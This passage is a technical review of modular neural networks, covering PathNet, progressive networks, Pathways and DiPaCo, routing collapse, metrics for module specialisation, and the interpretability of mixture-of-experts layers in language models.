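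The game results are also the best runs from searches over hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. On Atari, the search covered 243 runs for PathNet and 45 for the controls. If scores varied only by luck and followed a bell curve, the best of 243 runs would average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.2 for the best of 45. The larger search probably accounts for some of PathNet's lead.

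Module reuse can't account for all of PathNet's advantage. On one Labyrinth level, where the player has to collect apples and avoid lemons, PathNet also scored higher on average across all 243 settings, even when this level came first and there were no old modules to reuse.

### Overlap between pathways

For the digit tasks, Fernando and colleagues found no correlation between the speedup and the number of modules from task A's best pathway that were present in the population of pathways at the end of task B. If reuse causes the speedup, one might expect a larger speedup when the pathways for the two tasks share more modules.

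The PathNet paper's explanation is that PathNet finds the right amount of overlap for each pair of tasks. Fine-tuning reuses the whole pathway, and on the digit tasks it was slower than training from scratch. More overlap would therefore not generally help, and a good search would use only as much as the tasks required.

The gain may not come from reuse, because the controls had no evolving pathways and evolution alone could have helped. PathNet learning from scratch scored 1.25 on one Labyrinth level and 1.10 on another, so it is a better baseline for judging reuse than a fixed pathway.

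| Second level | PathNet from scratch | PathNet after another level |
|---|---|---|
| Stairway to Melon | 1.25 | 1.05 or 2.95 |
| Seek Avoid Arena | 1.10 | 1.05 or 1.15 |

By this standard, earlier learning helped a lot in one case and slightly in another, but did some harm in the other two. Fernando and colleagues also report that PathNet transferred no better than fine-tuning unless they reset the unused modules, so fresh modules seem to have mattered as well as old ones.

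The best evidence for reuse comes from two sets of small photographs, one of house numbers and the other CIFAR. PathNet trained for 500 generations on each, in both orders. Its accuracy on house numbers was 25.5% when they came first and 35.7% when they came second. On CIFAR, the corresponding accuracies were 35.3% and 39.8%. Only the frozen pathway kept its trained weights between tasks, so it must have caused the difference. These accuracies are low, though, and the frozen modules may simply have given training a better starting point than random weights.

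The overlap measure is also crude. Among 64 random pathways, almost every frozen module will appear in at least one, so a high count at the end may mean only that the population hasn't settled on one pathway. The lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. A better test would fix the overlap at different levels and compare how quickly the network learned task B.

### Progressive networks

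PathNet resembles an earlier design with a simpler way of reusing old work. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task a complete new network, called a column, and froze the earlier ones. Each layer of the new column receives the activations of its own previous layer and those of the same layer in every older column. For layer *i* of column *k*, the formula is

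*h*(*k*, *i*) = *f*(*W*(*k*, *i*) *h*(*k*, *i* − 1) + Σ *U*(*k*, *j*, *i*) *h*(*j*, *i* − 1))

where the sum covers the older columns *j*. The new column learns both *W* and *U*. It can ignore an old column by making the weights in *U* small, whereas PathNet has to search for a pathway that leaves the old modules out.

Rusu and colleagues also tested a frozen first column with random weights, a control that the PathNet experiments lacked. The table shows mean scores as percentages of the scores achieved by a single column trained only on the target game.

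| Network | Variants of Pong | Atari | Labyrinth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column, fully fine-tuned | 181 | 133 | 235 |
| Two columns, the first random | 134 | 96 | 185 |
| Two columns, the first trained | 209 | 132 | 491 |

On the Pong variants, a random column produced nearly a third as much improvement as a trained one, so some of the benefit of a modular design can come from its extra capacity. The trained column's much larger improvement is good evidence that the network also used what it had learned. A few very high scores raised the Labyrinth means, and the medians were 112, 108 and 115.

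They then measured how much the new column depended on the old ones by adding noise to a single layer of one column and recording how far the score fell. A faster calculation gave similar results. When the network moved from Pong to a mirror image of the game, it reused its early visual layers but had to relearn most of the layer after them, because the paddle and ball were in different places.

Across Atari games, transfer was best when the network combined old visual features with new ones, and worst when it relied entirely on the old ones. This suggests another explanation for the lack of correlation between speedup and overlap in PathNet. If moderate reuse works best, speedup could depend strongly on overlap without the two rising together.

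This reuse makes progressive networks large. In the basic design, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of columns, although the later columns used less of their capacity. Someone also has to specify the task so that the network uses the right column.

### Position, history and function

A PathNet module has a position in the network and a training history, but no assigned function. An analyst can check whether a module named `find[dogs]` finds dogs, but has to use the behaviour of module 7 in PathNet's second layer to infer what it does.

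Adding the modules' outputs makes this harder. Suppose two active modules output (3, 1) and (1, 2). The next layer receives their sum, (4, 3), which it would also receive if they output (4, 0) and (0, 3), or (4, 3) and (0, 0). An analyst can record each output before the addition, but the later layers depend only on the sum, so the final error is the same however the modules divide it. The gradient with respect to each module's output also equals the gradient with respect to the sum. Two modules can therefore each compute half of a useful function that neither computes alone.

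A PathNet module can belong to many pathways during the search, so it may have trained with different sets of other modules, and its contribution may depend on which of those modules are active. In a progressive network, each older column has its own connections to the new one, so an analyst can at least see which column a signal came from.

Freezing the weights on task A's pathway guarantees that the pathway, run with its original output layer, gives exactly the same answers after training on task B as it did before. As with progressive networks, this guarantee requires knowing which task is being performed.

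A frozen module won't necessarily do the same job in task B. A module in the second layer may now receive a sum that includes the outputs of new modules, which it never received during training. Its weights are the same, but it may contribute differently to the answer. This can't happen to an old column in a progressive network, because signals pass only from old columns to new ones.

Frozen modules also use up space. Three tasks with no modules in common could occupy nine of the ten modules in every layer, leaving little room for a fourth. Fernando and colleagues tested only two tasks in sequence, so they didn't show how well PathNet would work with the many users and tasks they imagined.

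### Pathways and evolving multitask systems

In 2021 Jeff Dean, a senior Google researcher, described a similar goal in the post *Introducing Pathways*. A single model would handle thousands or millions of tasks, run only the relevant parts for each, and combine existing skills to learn new ones. For example, learning to predict the height of land from aerial photographs might help it predict how floodwater would flow. The post doesn't mention PathNet, and the system it describes was still a goal.

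Gesmundo and Dean (2022), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Dynamic Introduction of Tasks in Large-scale Multitask Learning*, came closer to building one, for classifying images. They started with a 307-million-parameter image model already trained on a large collection of images. For each task, the system picks an existing model as a parent and creates a child from it. By default, each of the parent's layers has a 20% chance of being copied for further training, and the child shares the other layers in frozen form. The system discards the child if it does no better than its parent, and keeps only the best model for the task.

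The final system handled 69 tasks with about 13.1 billion parameters. Each task used 2.3% of them, which is roughly the size of the original model. Sixty-nine separate copies of that model would have had about 21.2 billion parameters, so sharing reduced the total by around 38%. Accuracy on CIFAR10 reached 99.49%, compared with 99.15% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. The gain came from both sharing and a long process of repeated training and selection, and it isn't clear how much each contributed.

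Gesmundo and Dean also traced which data each layer had trained on after the original model. On average, the layers in one version of the CIFAR10 model had spent 46.1% of their training steps on ImageNet, 35.9% on CIFAR100 and the remaining 18% on CIFAR10. So a layer in the CIFAR10 model may have received most of its later training on other tasks.

Such a history suggests what a module may have learned, but doesn't establish what it does. One model estimated the distance to the nearest vehicle in a photograph. Its ancestors had trained on estimating the distance to the nearest object and on counting vehicles. Gesmundo and Dean conclude that the model combined the two skills, which is plausible, but they did not test whether some of its layers recognise vehicles and others judge distance.

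The history is still useful for handling private data. The system can prevent other tasks from using or copying any layer trained on a task's private data, and deleting those layers removes what the system learned from it. The modules can therefore be separated by the data that trained them, even though nobody knows what each one computes.

### Paths through a language model

*DiPaCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applied paths to language models, mainly to divide training among groups of computers with slow connections between them. Its largest network has two levels of 16 modules. A path uses one module from each level, so there are 256 paths, each with 150 million parameters.

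During training, a router assigns each document to one path based on its first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mixture-of-experts models usually route each token separately. The router first groups similar documents, then learns to predict which path will give the rest of a document the highest probability. Each path trains on its own documents, and every few hundred steps the paths that share a module average their changes to it. Shared modules therefore keep changing and lack the protection that freezing provides.

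The network matched an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters when the router could choose a new path every 64 tokens during testing. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 11.38, compared with 11.41 for the ordinary model. Training took 45% less time but far more total computation, because so many paths trained in parallel.

Douillard and colleagues also varied how much the paths shared, using 64 paths and the same amount of computation in each case.

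| Sharing between paths | Total parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 150 million | 14.96 |
| Two levels of eight shared modules | 1.2 billion | 13.37 |
| Some shared modules, some separate | 5.3 billion | 12.70 |
| Nothing | 9.6 billion | 12.76 |

Sharing some modules worked about as well as sharing none and used little more than half the parameters. With 256 completely separate paths, each path had too little text and began to overfit, learning the details of its own documents at the expense of new ones. The network with shared modules avoided this. But these results don't show that the modules held distinct skills that the paths could recombine.

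### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing the part of DiPaCo that reduces communication between computers, in work such as *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). The original DiLoCo method trains an ordinary model on many machines and needs no modules. Work on independent paths continues in smaller research projects. *PaPaformer* (2025), for example, describes a language model whose parallel paths are trained separately, then joined and trained together.

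Google regularly uses Pathways as training software. Google DeepMind's model cards for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026) and Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) both list it. This doesn't mean that these models work as the 2021 post described. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Dean said that Google trained its Gemini models with Pathways but did not yet use some of its capabilities.

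Sparse activation, another part of the plan, is also in use. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025), the model is a sparse mixture of experts, but it is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", so Google did not make it by adding modules to an older one.

Dean told Patel that the paths in current mixture-of-experts models "merge back together very fast", and that he would like separate teams to develop modules for particular languages or kinds of programming. He said Google would first need evidence that this approach was better. Shazeer, who helped to invent the modern mixture-of-experts layer, said one practical reason to keep training models from scratch is that researchers can compare two complete training runs more easily than two models with different histories. Both thought that replacing one module in an otherwise frozen model might eventually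 reduce the computation needed for such comparisons.

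## Specialisation and how it is measured

Specialisation is the degree to which different modules handle different kinds of input or operation. In PathNet and most other networks that learn their own routing, the modules have no labels to check their behaviour against, so researchers usually begin by recording which modules the router uses for which inputs. A network has collapsed when the router hardly uses some modules and others handle several kinds of input or operation.

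### How collapse starts

Suppose two modules start with random weights and module A happens to make slightly smaller errors than module B. The router sends more inputs to A, so A gets more training and improves. B still makes its original errors, and the router therefore chooses A even more often. Eventually A handles every input, although B might have done just as well with the same training.

Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, describe this feedback in networks whose routers make hard choices. In their example, data points are scattered along two different straight lines, and each module is also a straight line. Ideally, two of the modules would fit one line each. But if one module starts out closer to the points than the others, it gets nearly all the training and ends up fitting both lines poorly.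 The router correctly selects this module as the current best at every stage, and it would have to use worse modules for a long time before it became clear that they could improve.

Kirsch, Kunze and Barber had identified the problem in *Modular Networks* (2018) and called it module collapse. They separated the two kinds of learning, first assigning groups of examples to modules and then training the modules on them. Other methods reward the router for varying its choices, or give it only a task label and not the input. A badly chosen reward can also cause collapse. The first routing network, from 2017, gave its router a small bonus for choosing modules that were already chosen often, so that different inputs would share them. Rosenbaum and colleagues report that this could make the router's choices less varied, and a later version turned the bonus into a penalty.

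A router can also divide the data too finely. For example, if three modules multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8, a router that applies up to three of them in a row can produce 19 different slopes. If the data follow one straight line with some noise, the router can give each small group of points its own slope and fit the noise. Rosenbaum and colleagues see this kind of overfitting as the opposite end of a scale from collapse, where the router distinguishes too little between inputs.

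### What gates and experts learn

Using the modules evenly rules out collapse but does not guarantee a sensible division of labour. Krishnamurthy and Watkins (2021), in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, examined this in small networks with several experts and a gate, or router. The gate gives each expert a weight, and the output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs.

On a toy problem with six well-separated groups of points, two experts divided the groups cleanly between them. Three other ways of training or combining the experts, including the algorithm from Kirsch and colleagues, divided them less cleanly. With handwritten digits, even the method that worked on the toy problem used only three of its five experts, and one of these handled most of the images. Mixing digits with pictures of clothes didn't help, and one expert learned both sandals and the digit 4.

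Krishnamurthy and Watkins then checked whether a clean division was possible. They trained each of five experts on its own pair of digits, froze the experts, and trained a gate to choose between them. The gate learned to send each digit to the right expert. Next they froze this gate and trained five new experts with it, and did the same with a gate from ordinary joint training. The experts trained with the first gate learned faster and made fewer errors. So a clean division existed and was no worse than the one from joint training, but joint training hadn't produced it. Some of the advantage may come from using all five experts, since the jointly trained gate used only three, rather than from how the digits were divided.

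They suspect that experts that learn early take training data from the others. When they gave one of two experts a higher learning rate, it received more of the examples throughout training. A penalty on uneven use spread the digits over more experts, but the gate still sent 7s to two experts and 2s to two experts, with one expert receiving both digits.

### Networks trained on known rules

With real images, it is hard to say how the task should be divided among modules. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by generating data from their own rules. Each example contains some numbers and a label for the rule to apply. For instance, if the numbers are 1 and 2, the answer is 3 under addition and 2 under multiplication.

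The rules in the simplest experiments were weighted sums. For rule *c* the answer is

*y* = *α*(*c*) *x*₁ + *β*(*c*) *x*₂

with randomly chosen weights *α* and *β* for each rule. Other experiments used sequences. In one kind, a rule determined which other items in the sequence to look up and how to combine what was found there. In another, it determined how to update a running state. Half the experiments asked for the number itself and half only for its sign.

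Mittal and colleagues compared four types of network, with one module per rule in the modular ones:

| Type | Who decides how much each module contributes | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | No one, since there is only one network | – |
| Modular | Each module gives itself a score | The numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | A separate learned router | The rule label only |
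| GT-Modular | The researchers | The rule label, one module per rule |

"GT" stands for ground truth. All four types received the rule label as part of their input, so GT-Modular's only advantage was a correct assignment of modules to rules. Given enough capacity, each type in the table can compute anything that the types below it can. So if the ordinary modular network does worse than GT-Modular, it is because training didn't find the better solution.

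Mittal and colleagues tested five different numbers of rules, from 2 to 32, and five network sizes. For each combination, they drew five random sets of rules and trained networks from five random starts, about 20,000 networks in all.

### Scoring a table of module use

Collapse and specialisation were measured by recording how much each module contributed under each rule. For example, with two equally common rules, the router might use module 1 with probability 0.8 and module 2 with probability 0.2 under the first rule, and with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 under the second.

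Worst-case collapse depends on the least-used module. With *R* rules and *R* modules, it is

*C* = 1 − *R* × min *p*(*m*)

where *p*(*m*) is the overall use of module *m*. Here module 1 has an overall use of (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55 and module 2 has 0.45, so *C* = 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10. A score of 0 means that all modules get equal use, and 1 means that at least one gets none.

Inverse mutual information measures how little the choice of module reveals about the rule:

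*S* = 1 − (1 / log *R*) Σ *p*(*m*, *r*) log [*p*(*m*, *r*) / (*p*(*m*) *p*(*r*))]

The sum runs over every pair of module and rule, and *p*(*m*, *r*) is how often they occur together. In the example, these probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10 for the first rule, and 0.15 and 0.35 for the second. With logarithms to base 2, the four terms are 0.216, −0.117, −0.131 and 0.223, which add up to 0.19. Since log 2 is 1, *S* is about 0.81, where 0 would mean perfect specialisation.

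| Pattern of use | Under rule 1 | Under rule 2 | Worst-case collapse | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The example above | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Even use | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| One module for everything | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

If both modules contribute equally whatever the rule, they get a perfect score on the collapse measure but the worst possible score on the specialisation measure. A designer who checks only that every module is used could not tell the first row of the table from the third.

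Someone who knew only which module had run could guess the rule correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing blindly. The score of 0.81 may look harsh given that improvement, but mutual information is low when the module is only a weak clue to the rule.

The two scores can also differ in the other direction. For example, four rules might be divided among four modules so that modules 1 and 2 take one rule each, module 4 takes two, and module 3 takes none. Worst-case collapse is then 1, the maximum, but inverse mutual information is only 0.25, because knowing which module was used still reveals a good deal about the rule. Mittal and colleagues also used an average version of the collapse score and two more measures of specialisation. One compares the table of module use with the nearest table that has exactly one module per rule. The other measures whether module use changes to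 match when the rules become more or less common.

### Even use and specialisation in photographs

The same difference appears with real images. Rossigneux and Haroun divided one layer of an image classifier into blocks of neurons and trained it on photographs in 100 classes. Their method keeps the block with the strongest total activation on and sets the others to zero. Two extra terms in the loss, neither of which uses the class labels, make this choice decisive for each image but balanced across many images.

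They compared this with a router trained in the usual way and with a "clustered" network. The clustered network uses the method from *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), which adds a penalty to the loss so that the weights form groups with few connections between them. All its blocks run on every image, so for this network the table counts the most active block as the one in use.

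| Method | Blocks | Effective number in use | Information about the class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 4 | 3.83 | 0.035 | 57.9% |
| Learned router | 4 | 3.25 | 0.361 | 57.6% |
| Competing blocks | 4 | 3.97 | 0.460 | 57.9% |
| Clustered | 16 | 15.09 | 0.041 | 57.6% |
| Learned router | 16 | 14.34 | 0.325 | 51.0% |
| Competing blocks | 16 | 15.52 | 0.468 | 56.8% |

The effective number of blocks in use is the exponential of the entropy of block use, and equals the total number of blocks when all are used equally. The information column gives the mutual information between block choice and class as a share of its maximum, so higher is better. With four blocks, the clustered network used its blocks more evenly than the learned router did, but its choice of block carried about a tenth as much information about the class.

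Golechha and colleagues found that their clustered networks were no more specialised by task, although the circuits inside them (the sets of connections needed for a particular task) were smaller. Separating the weights can therefore make a network easier to trace without giving its parts different tasks.

### What training finds

In the experiments with known rules, GT-Modular performed best in most comparisons. It also learned faster, and it kept its advantage on longer sequences and on inputs with a wider spread of values than those in training. Perfect specialisation helped a lot when there were many rules, but with only a few, the monolithic network did about as well as the modular ones, and sometimes better.

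The ordinary modular network usually beat the monolithic one, but only slightly. Its modules were more specialised than they would be if used at random, but far from having one module for each rule. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew, so the gap to GT-Modular was widest on tasks with the most rules, where specialisation would have helped most.

Part of the reason may be that assignments giving each rule its own module quickly become rare as the number of rules grows. If two rules each picked one of two modules at random, they would pick different modules half the time. With 32 rules and 32 modules, every rule would pick a different module less than once in five trillion attempts. Training does much better than random choice, but it still has to find one of these rare assignments.

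Modular-op is the most informative comparison because its router received only the rule label, which was all it needed, and not the numbers. Rosenbaum and colleagues had recommended routing on such labels to avoid collapse. This helped only a little. Modular-op still collapsed and still specialised poorly with many rules, so routers using the wrong information is not the main problem. Training on the final error apparently does too little to separate the rules between modules, because a module that also receives the rule label can learn to apply several of them.

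These results come from a narrow setting. Mittal and colleagues used soft routing throughout, didn't tune the training settings for each type of network, and added no penalty for uneven use of the modules, though they suggest that such penalties might help. The number of modules always matched the number of rules, which nobody could arrange for a real task, and the rules themselves were simple. But training data were unlimited and free of noise, which should have made the right division easier to find. The experiments are good evidence that end-to-end training doesn't find that division by default, but much weaker evidence about how a large model with a carefully designed router would behave.

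### What a usage table leaves out

Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that when the routing is learned, each module's specialisation is unknown. A table of module use shows when each module runs, but not what it computes.

If a router sends every addition problem to module 1 and every multiplication problem to module 2, inverse mutual information is 0. But if both modules receive the rule label, each may have learned both operations, and they could even be identical. Or module 1 may do only part of the addition, with later layers doing the rest. In Mittal and colleagues' networks, a decoder shared by all the modules turned their output into the final answer, so even GT-Modular guaranteed only that each rule had its own module, not that the module did all the computation for that rule.

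Krishnamurthy and Watkins found a more extreme case, in which an expert gave the same answer to every input. If the gate sends only 4s to an expert that always answers "4", the expert appears in the table as a perfect specialist in recognising 4s. But the gate is doing the recognising, so the expert would be useless in any other network.

Rossigneux and Haroun found that a module can show a specialised pattern of use and still be unable to work by itself. They trained a second version of their network with the same two extra loss terms but left all the blocks switched on. The most active block still varied with the class of the image. But when they kept only that block during testing, the network did not work reliably, because each block had learned to depend on the others. Conversely, in the version trained with one block at a time, switching on all the blocks in one layer lowered accuracy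 from 58.1% to 53.5%, and doing so in two layers lowered it from 59.4% to 36.2%.

### Measuring what a module contains

Another approach is to examine the activations inside each module. Béna and Goodman had to do this with their two boxes of neurons, since both boxes run on every input and there is no router to record. For each box, they measured how strongly it was linked to its own digit and to the other box's digit, and calculated

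specialisation = (own − other) / (own + other)

One of their three measures of this link, the weight mask, looked for the 5% of the network's weights most useful for recognising a given digit and counted how many lay in each box. Another, the correlation measure, checked whether a box's activations stayed similar when its own digit stayed the same and the other changed.

The third was a probe, a small classifier trained to read a digit from a box. They found that a probe with access to all of a box's activations could recognise the digit very well even if the box's internal weights were random and untrained, because the activations still contained the image in some form and the probe was doing the recognising. To prevent this, they passed each box's output through a layer of only five neurons and trained the probe on those, since five numbers can carry the identity of a digit but not much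 of the image.

The probe and correlation measures began to rise only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections remained (*Q* above 0.49). At that limit, the boxes can still have about 100 connections in each direction, far more than they need to exchange a single bit. The weight mask measure began to rise earlier, but only slightly until *Q* was about 0.4.

The later version tested what else encourages specialisation. Its formula rescales each accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1, then subtracts the score for the other digit from the score for the box's own digit. For example, if a probe reads a box's own digit with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 55%, and guessing gives 10%, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5, so the box's specialisation is 0.4.

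Béna and Goodman found that specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same, since recognising one then helped to predict the other. It was stronger when the modules received letters from two separate sets. When both modules received both images, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits alone, which suggests that limited resources encourage specialisation.

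The measures also missed one kind of division of labour. When each box had its own output and the more confident output was used as the answer, one box often produced most of the answers while the other supplied it with information. The first box had to recognise both digits, so it scored as unspecialised, although the two boxes clearly had different roles.

Specialisation could also change while the network processed a single example. These networks run for several steps, and when there were many connections between the modules, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. In another test, the digits appeared at different times. A module began to specialise in the other digit before its own appeared, then switched when it did. A single score for a module may therefore average over several roles.

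### When modules learn the intended functions

A more direct test compares a module's output with the function it ought to compute. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, did this for tasks of the form

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *χ*(*ψ*₁(*x*₁) + *ψ*₂(*x*₂))

where *χ*, *ψ*₁ and *ψ*₂ are each functions of one number. In their modular network, one module receives only *x*₁ and another only *x*₂, and later layers combine the outputs. The first target was a bell-shaped surface, exp(−2(*x*₁² + *x*₂²)). If the modules do what the formula suggests, each should compute a square.

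Training used only points where both inputs had the same sign. The modular network was usually about as accurate on points with opposite signs. A fully connected network was much less accurate on those points, as was a network that had the same narrow interface but received both inputs in its first layer. The latter result suggests that separate inputs mattered more than the interface.

The modules' outputs were squares, apart from a scale factor and an added constant. Training can't determine these two numbers, because the later layers can undo any scaling or shift. The modules also learned the right components in tasks built from randomly chosen waves.

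This is one of the clearest cases of modules learning the functions they were meant to learn. It depended on the task splitting into functions of one input each, on the researchers knowing that split and wiring the network to match it, and on the modules being deep enough. In a related task with four inputs and four modules, modules with only one layer often left part of their function to the layers after them. With two or more layers, each module mostly computed its whole function, however many layers followed.

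Even then, two or three runs in 20 found another solution. In a simplified version of that solution, each module outputs *x*² for positive inputs and −*x*² for negative ones, and the later layers compute exp(−2|*s*|) from the sum *s*. This gives exactly the right answer when both inputs have the same sign. When they are 0.5 and −0.5, the modules' outputs cancel and the network outputs 1 instead of 0.37. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so that data can't show that one set of modules is more correct than the other.

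Qian and colleagues also looked for a way to make the split emerge on its own during training. They trained a fully connected network to compute four separate functions of four inputs and added random noise to its neurons. With noise of constant size, the network kept mixing the inputs and separating them again later. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, as it does in real neurons, the connections formed four separate groups, one for each input.

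They explain this by calculating how much error the noise adds. For one hidden layer it is proportional to

Σ *w*² |*h*|^*a*

where *h* is a neuron's activity, *w* is the weight of one of its outgoing connections, and the sum covers all such connections. For constant noise, *a* is 0 and the activity drops out. What remains is an ordinary penalty on large weights, which doesn't favour keeping the inputs apart. For noise that grows with activity, *a* is 1 or 2, and mixing inputs can increase the total. Adding a penalty of this form to the loss worked without any noise, though not in networks whose neurons level off at high activity.

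The drawback is that the network needs a lot of data. To learn that an output depends on only one input, it needs training points close enough together to show that changing the other inputs has no effect. The space those points must cover grows with every input. Qian and colleagues estimate that if *m* points are enough to learn a function of one input, discovering *D* separate functions takes roughly *D* × *m*^*D* points. With *m* = 10 and *D* = 4, that is 40,000 points, ignoring constant factors. A network that already had the right wiring could in principle learn them from about ten points.

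## Mixture-of-experts layers in current language models

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. It is the most widely used modular design in large language models. A router learns which experts to use, as in the small networks that Mittal and colleagues trained. Developers of language models usually add a penalty for uneven use of the experts, which those small networks lacked.

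### How the layer works

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Feed-forward layers sit between the attention layers and process each token by itself. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router and a set of parallel experts replace the single network in a feed-forward layer.

The router multiplies the token's numbers *x* by a table of weights, which gives each expert a score *s*ᵢ. It converts the scores to probabilities,

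*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

and selects the *k* experts with the highest ones. If *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, the layer's output is

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*)

where the sum covers only the selected experts. Some models use *p*ᵢ as the weight *g*ᵢ, and others first rescale the selected probabilities so that they add up to 1. The model then adds *y* to the token's existing numbers.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and runs the two with the highest scores. A softmax converts the scores to probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the first two are rescaled to weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first two experts output (2, 0) and (0, 4), the layer outputs (1.46, 1.08). The other two experts do not run, and this token does not contribute to their training.

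Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which several research teams have examined, has 48 layers of 128 experts, and each token uses eight experts per layer, or 384 in total. Some models, such as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also have shared experts that run for every token.

### Load balancing

The usual protection against collapse is a load-balancing penalty, which Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write as

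*L* = *N* Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the router's average probability for that expert. With four experts and one running per token, even use gives a penalty of 1. If one expert gets 70% of the tokens and the others get 10% each, with average probabilities to match, the penalty is 2.08. If one expert gets every token, the penalty is 4. The share *f*ᵢ comes from counting tokens, so it has no useful gradient, but the gradient for *P*ᵢ lowers the router's probabilities for the busiest experts.

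This penalty can discourage useful specialisation. To reduce communication between processors, many training systems calculate it over a few documents at a time. If those documents are all about medicine, the penalty encourages the router to spread medical text over every expert. OLMoE, a small open model that appears in much of this research, was trained on batches of four million tokens, but its penalty was calculated over much smaller groups.

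### From specialisation to efficiency

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. Each expert was a complete small network, and a gating network set how much each one counted. They chose a loss that made the experts compete for examples instead of correcting one another's errors, so that each would learn a different part of the task.

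The purpose of the original design was therefore specialisation. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues built the modern version, with many experts inside a layer of a larger network, because it let a model have far more parameters without a matching increase in computation. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) write in *RouterInterp* that such models use 2–15% of their parameters for each input. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, also name efficiency as the main reason for adopting the design, and treat as an open question whether the experts are easier to interpret than an ordinary layer.

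### What an expert might be

Researchers have proposed at least five accounts of what a trained expert does.

| Account | What one expert would handle |
|---|---|
| Broad domain | All medical text |
| Token type | Prepositions, whatever the topic |
| Fine-grained operation | Closing brackets in LaTeX, a formatting language |
| Several unrelated specialities | Instructions in C++ code, and also herbs and spices |
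| Generalist | Some part of nearly every input |

Earlier work disagreed about whether experts specialise by subject. The OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE teams reported experts that favoured particular domains. The Mixtral team, however, found no obvious link between topic and choice of expert, and work on OpenMoE suggested that routing mostly depended on the token itself. Both sides counted how often the router chose each expert for different kinds of text. Five studies from 2026 tried other measurements or other ways of grouping the experts, and their conclusions seem hard to reconcile.

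### Experts as specialists in one operation

Herbst and colleagues first examined whether neurons were polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, so its activity alone doesn't reveal which one is present. They trained small classifiers to detect 58 concepts in grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text from the activity of one to 64 neurons. If a single neuron is enough to detect a concept, it is probably dedicated to that concept.

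Across 12 models, single neurons in experts did consistently better than single neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers. OLMoE did better than an ordinary model from the same family that used seven times as many parameters per token. Models that ran a smaller fraction of their experts also did better. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts, did better than Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8.

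The comparison favours the experts somewhat. Each expert's classifier used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert, and for each concept only the best expert counted. The router's filtering can also make the task too easy. If 90% of the tokens reaching an expert contain the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept is present gets an F1 of 0.95.

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts. For each one, they found the 20 passages where its weighted output was largest and had a language model describe what the expert did. A second model used the description to distinguish 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where other experts were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8. The tasks they described were often very narrow, such as completing chemical names that end in "-amine" or supplying Iranian place names.

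To check the labels, the researchers wrote new sentences in which a given expert should help predict a particular word, as "the" should lead to "room" in "the elephant in the room". The expert was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. On sentences written for other experts, it did not run in 80% of cases. These results are good evidence that the labels describe something real. However, the test measures only how strongly an expert's output points towards a word, and the researchers did not remove the expert to see whether the prediction changed.

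They also grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's preferred words differed from its layer's average. In late layers the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters, which they interpret as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. But splitting a cluster can reveal differences that had averaged out within it and can't hide any, so finer clusters would tend to produce larger differences whatever the experts did.

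### Experts with several unrelated specialities

Lasy and colleagues argue that one expert usually has many unrelated jobs. They looked for these jobs with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. For an activation *x*, it calculates

*z* = TopK(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)  and  *x̂* = *Vz* + *b*

where TopK keeps the largest few numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training makes *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Each entry of *z* is a feature, and because only a few are active at once, many features respond to a single recognisable thing.

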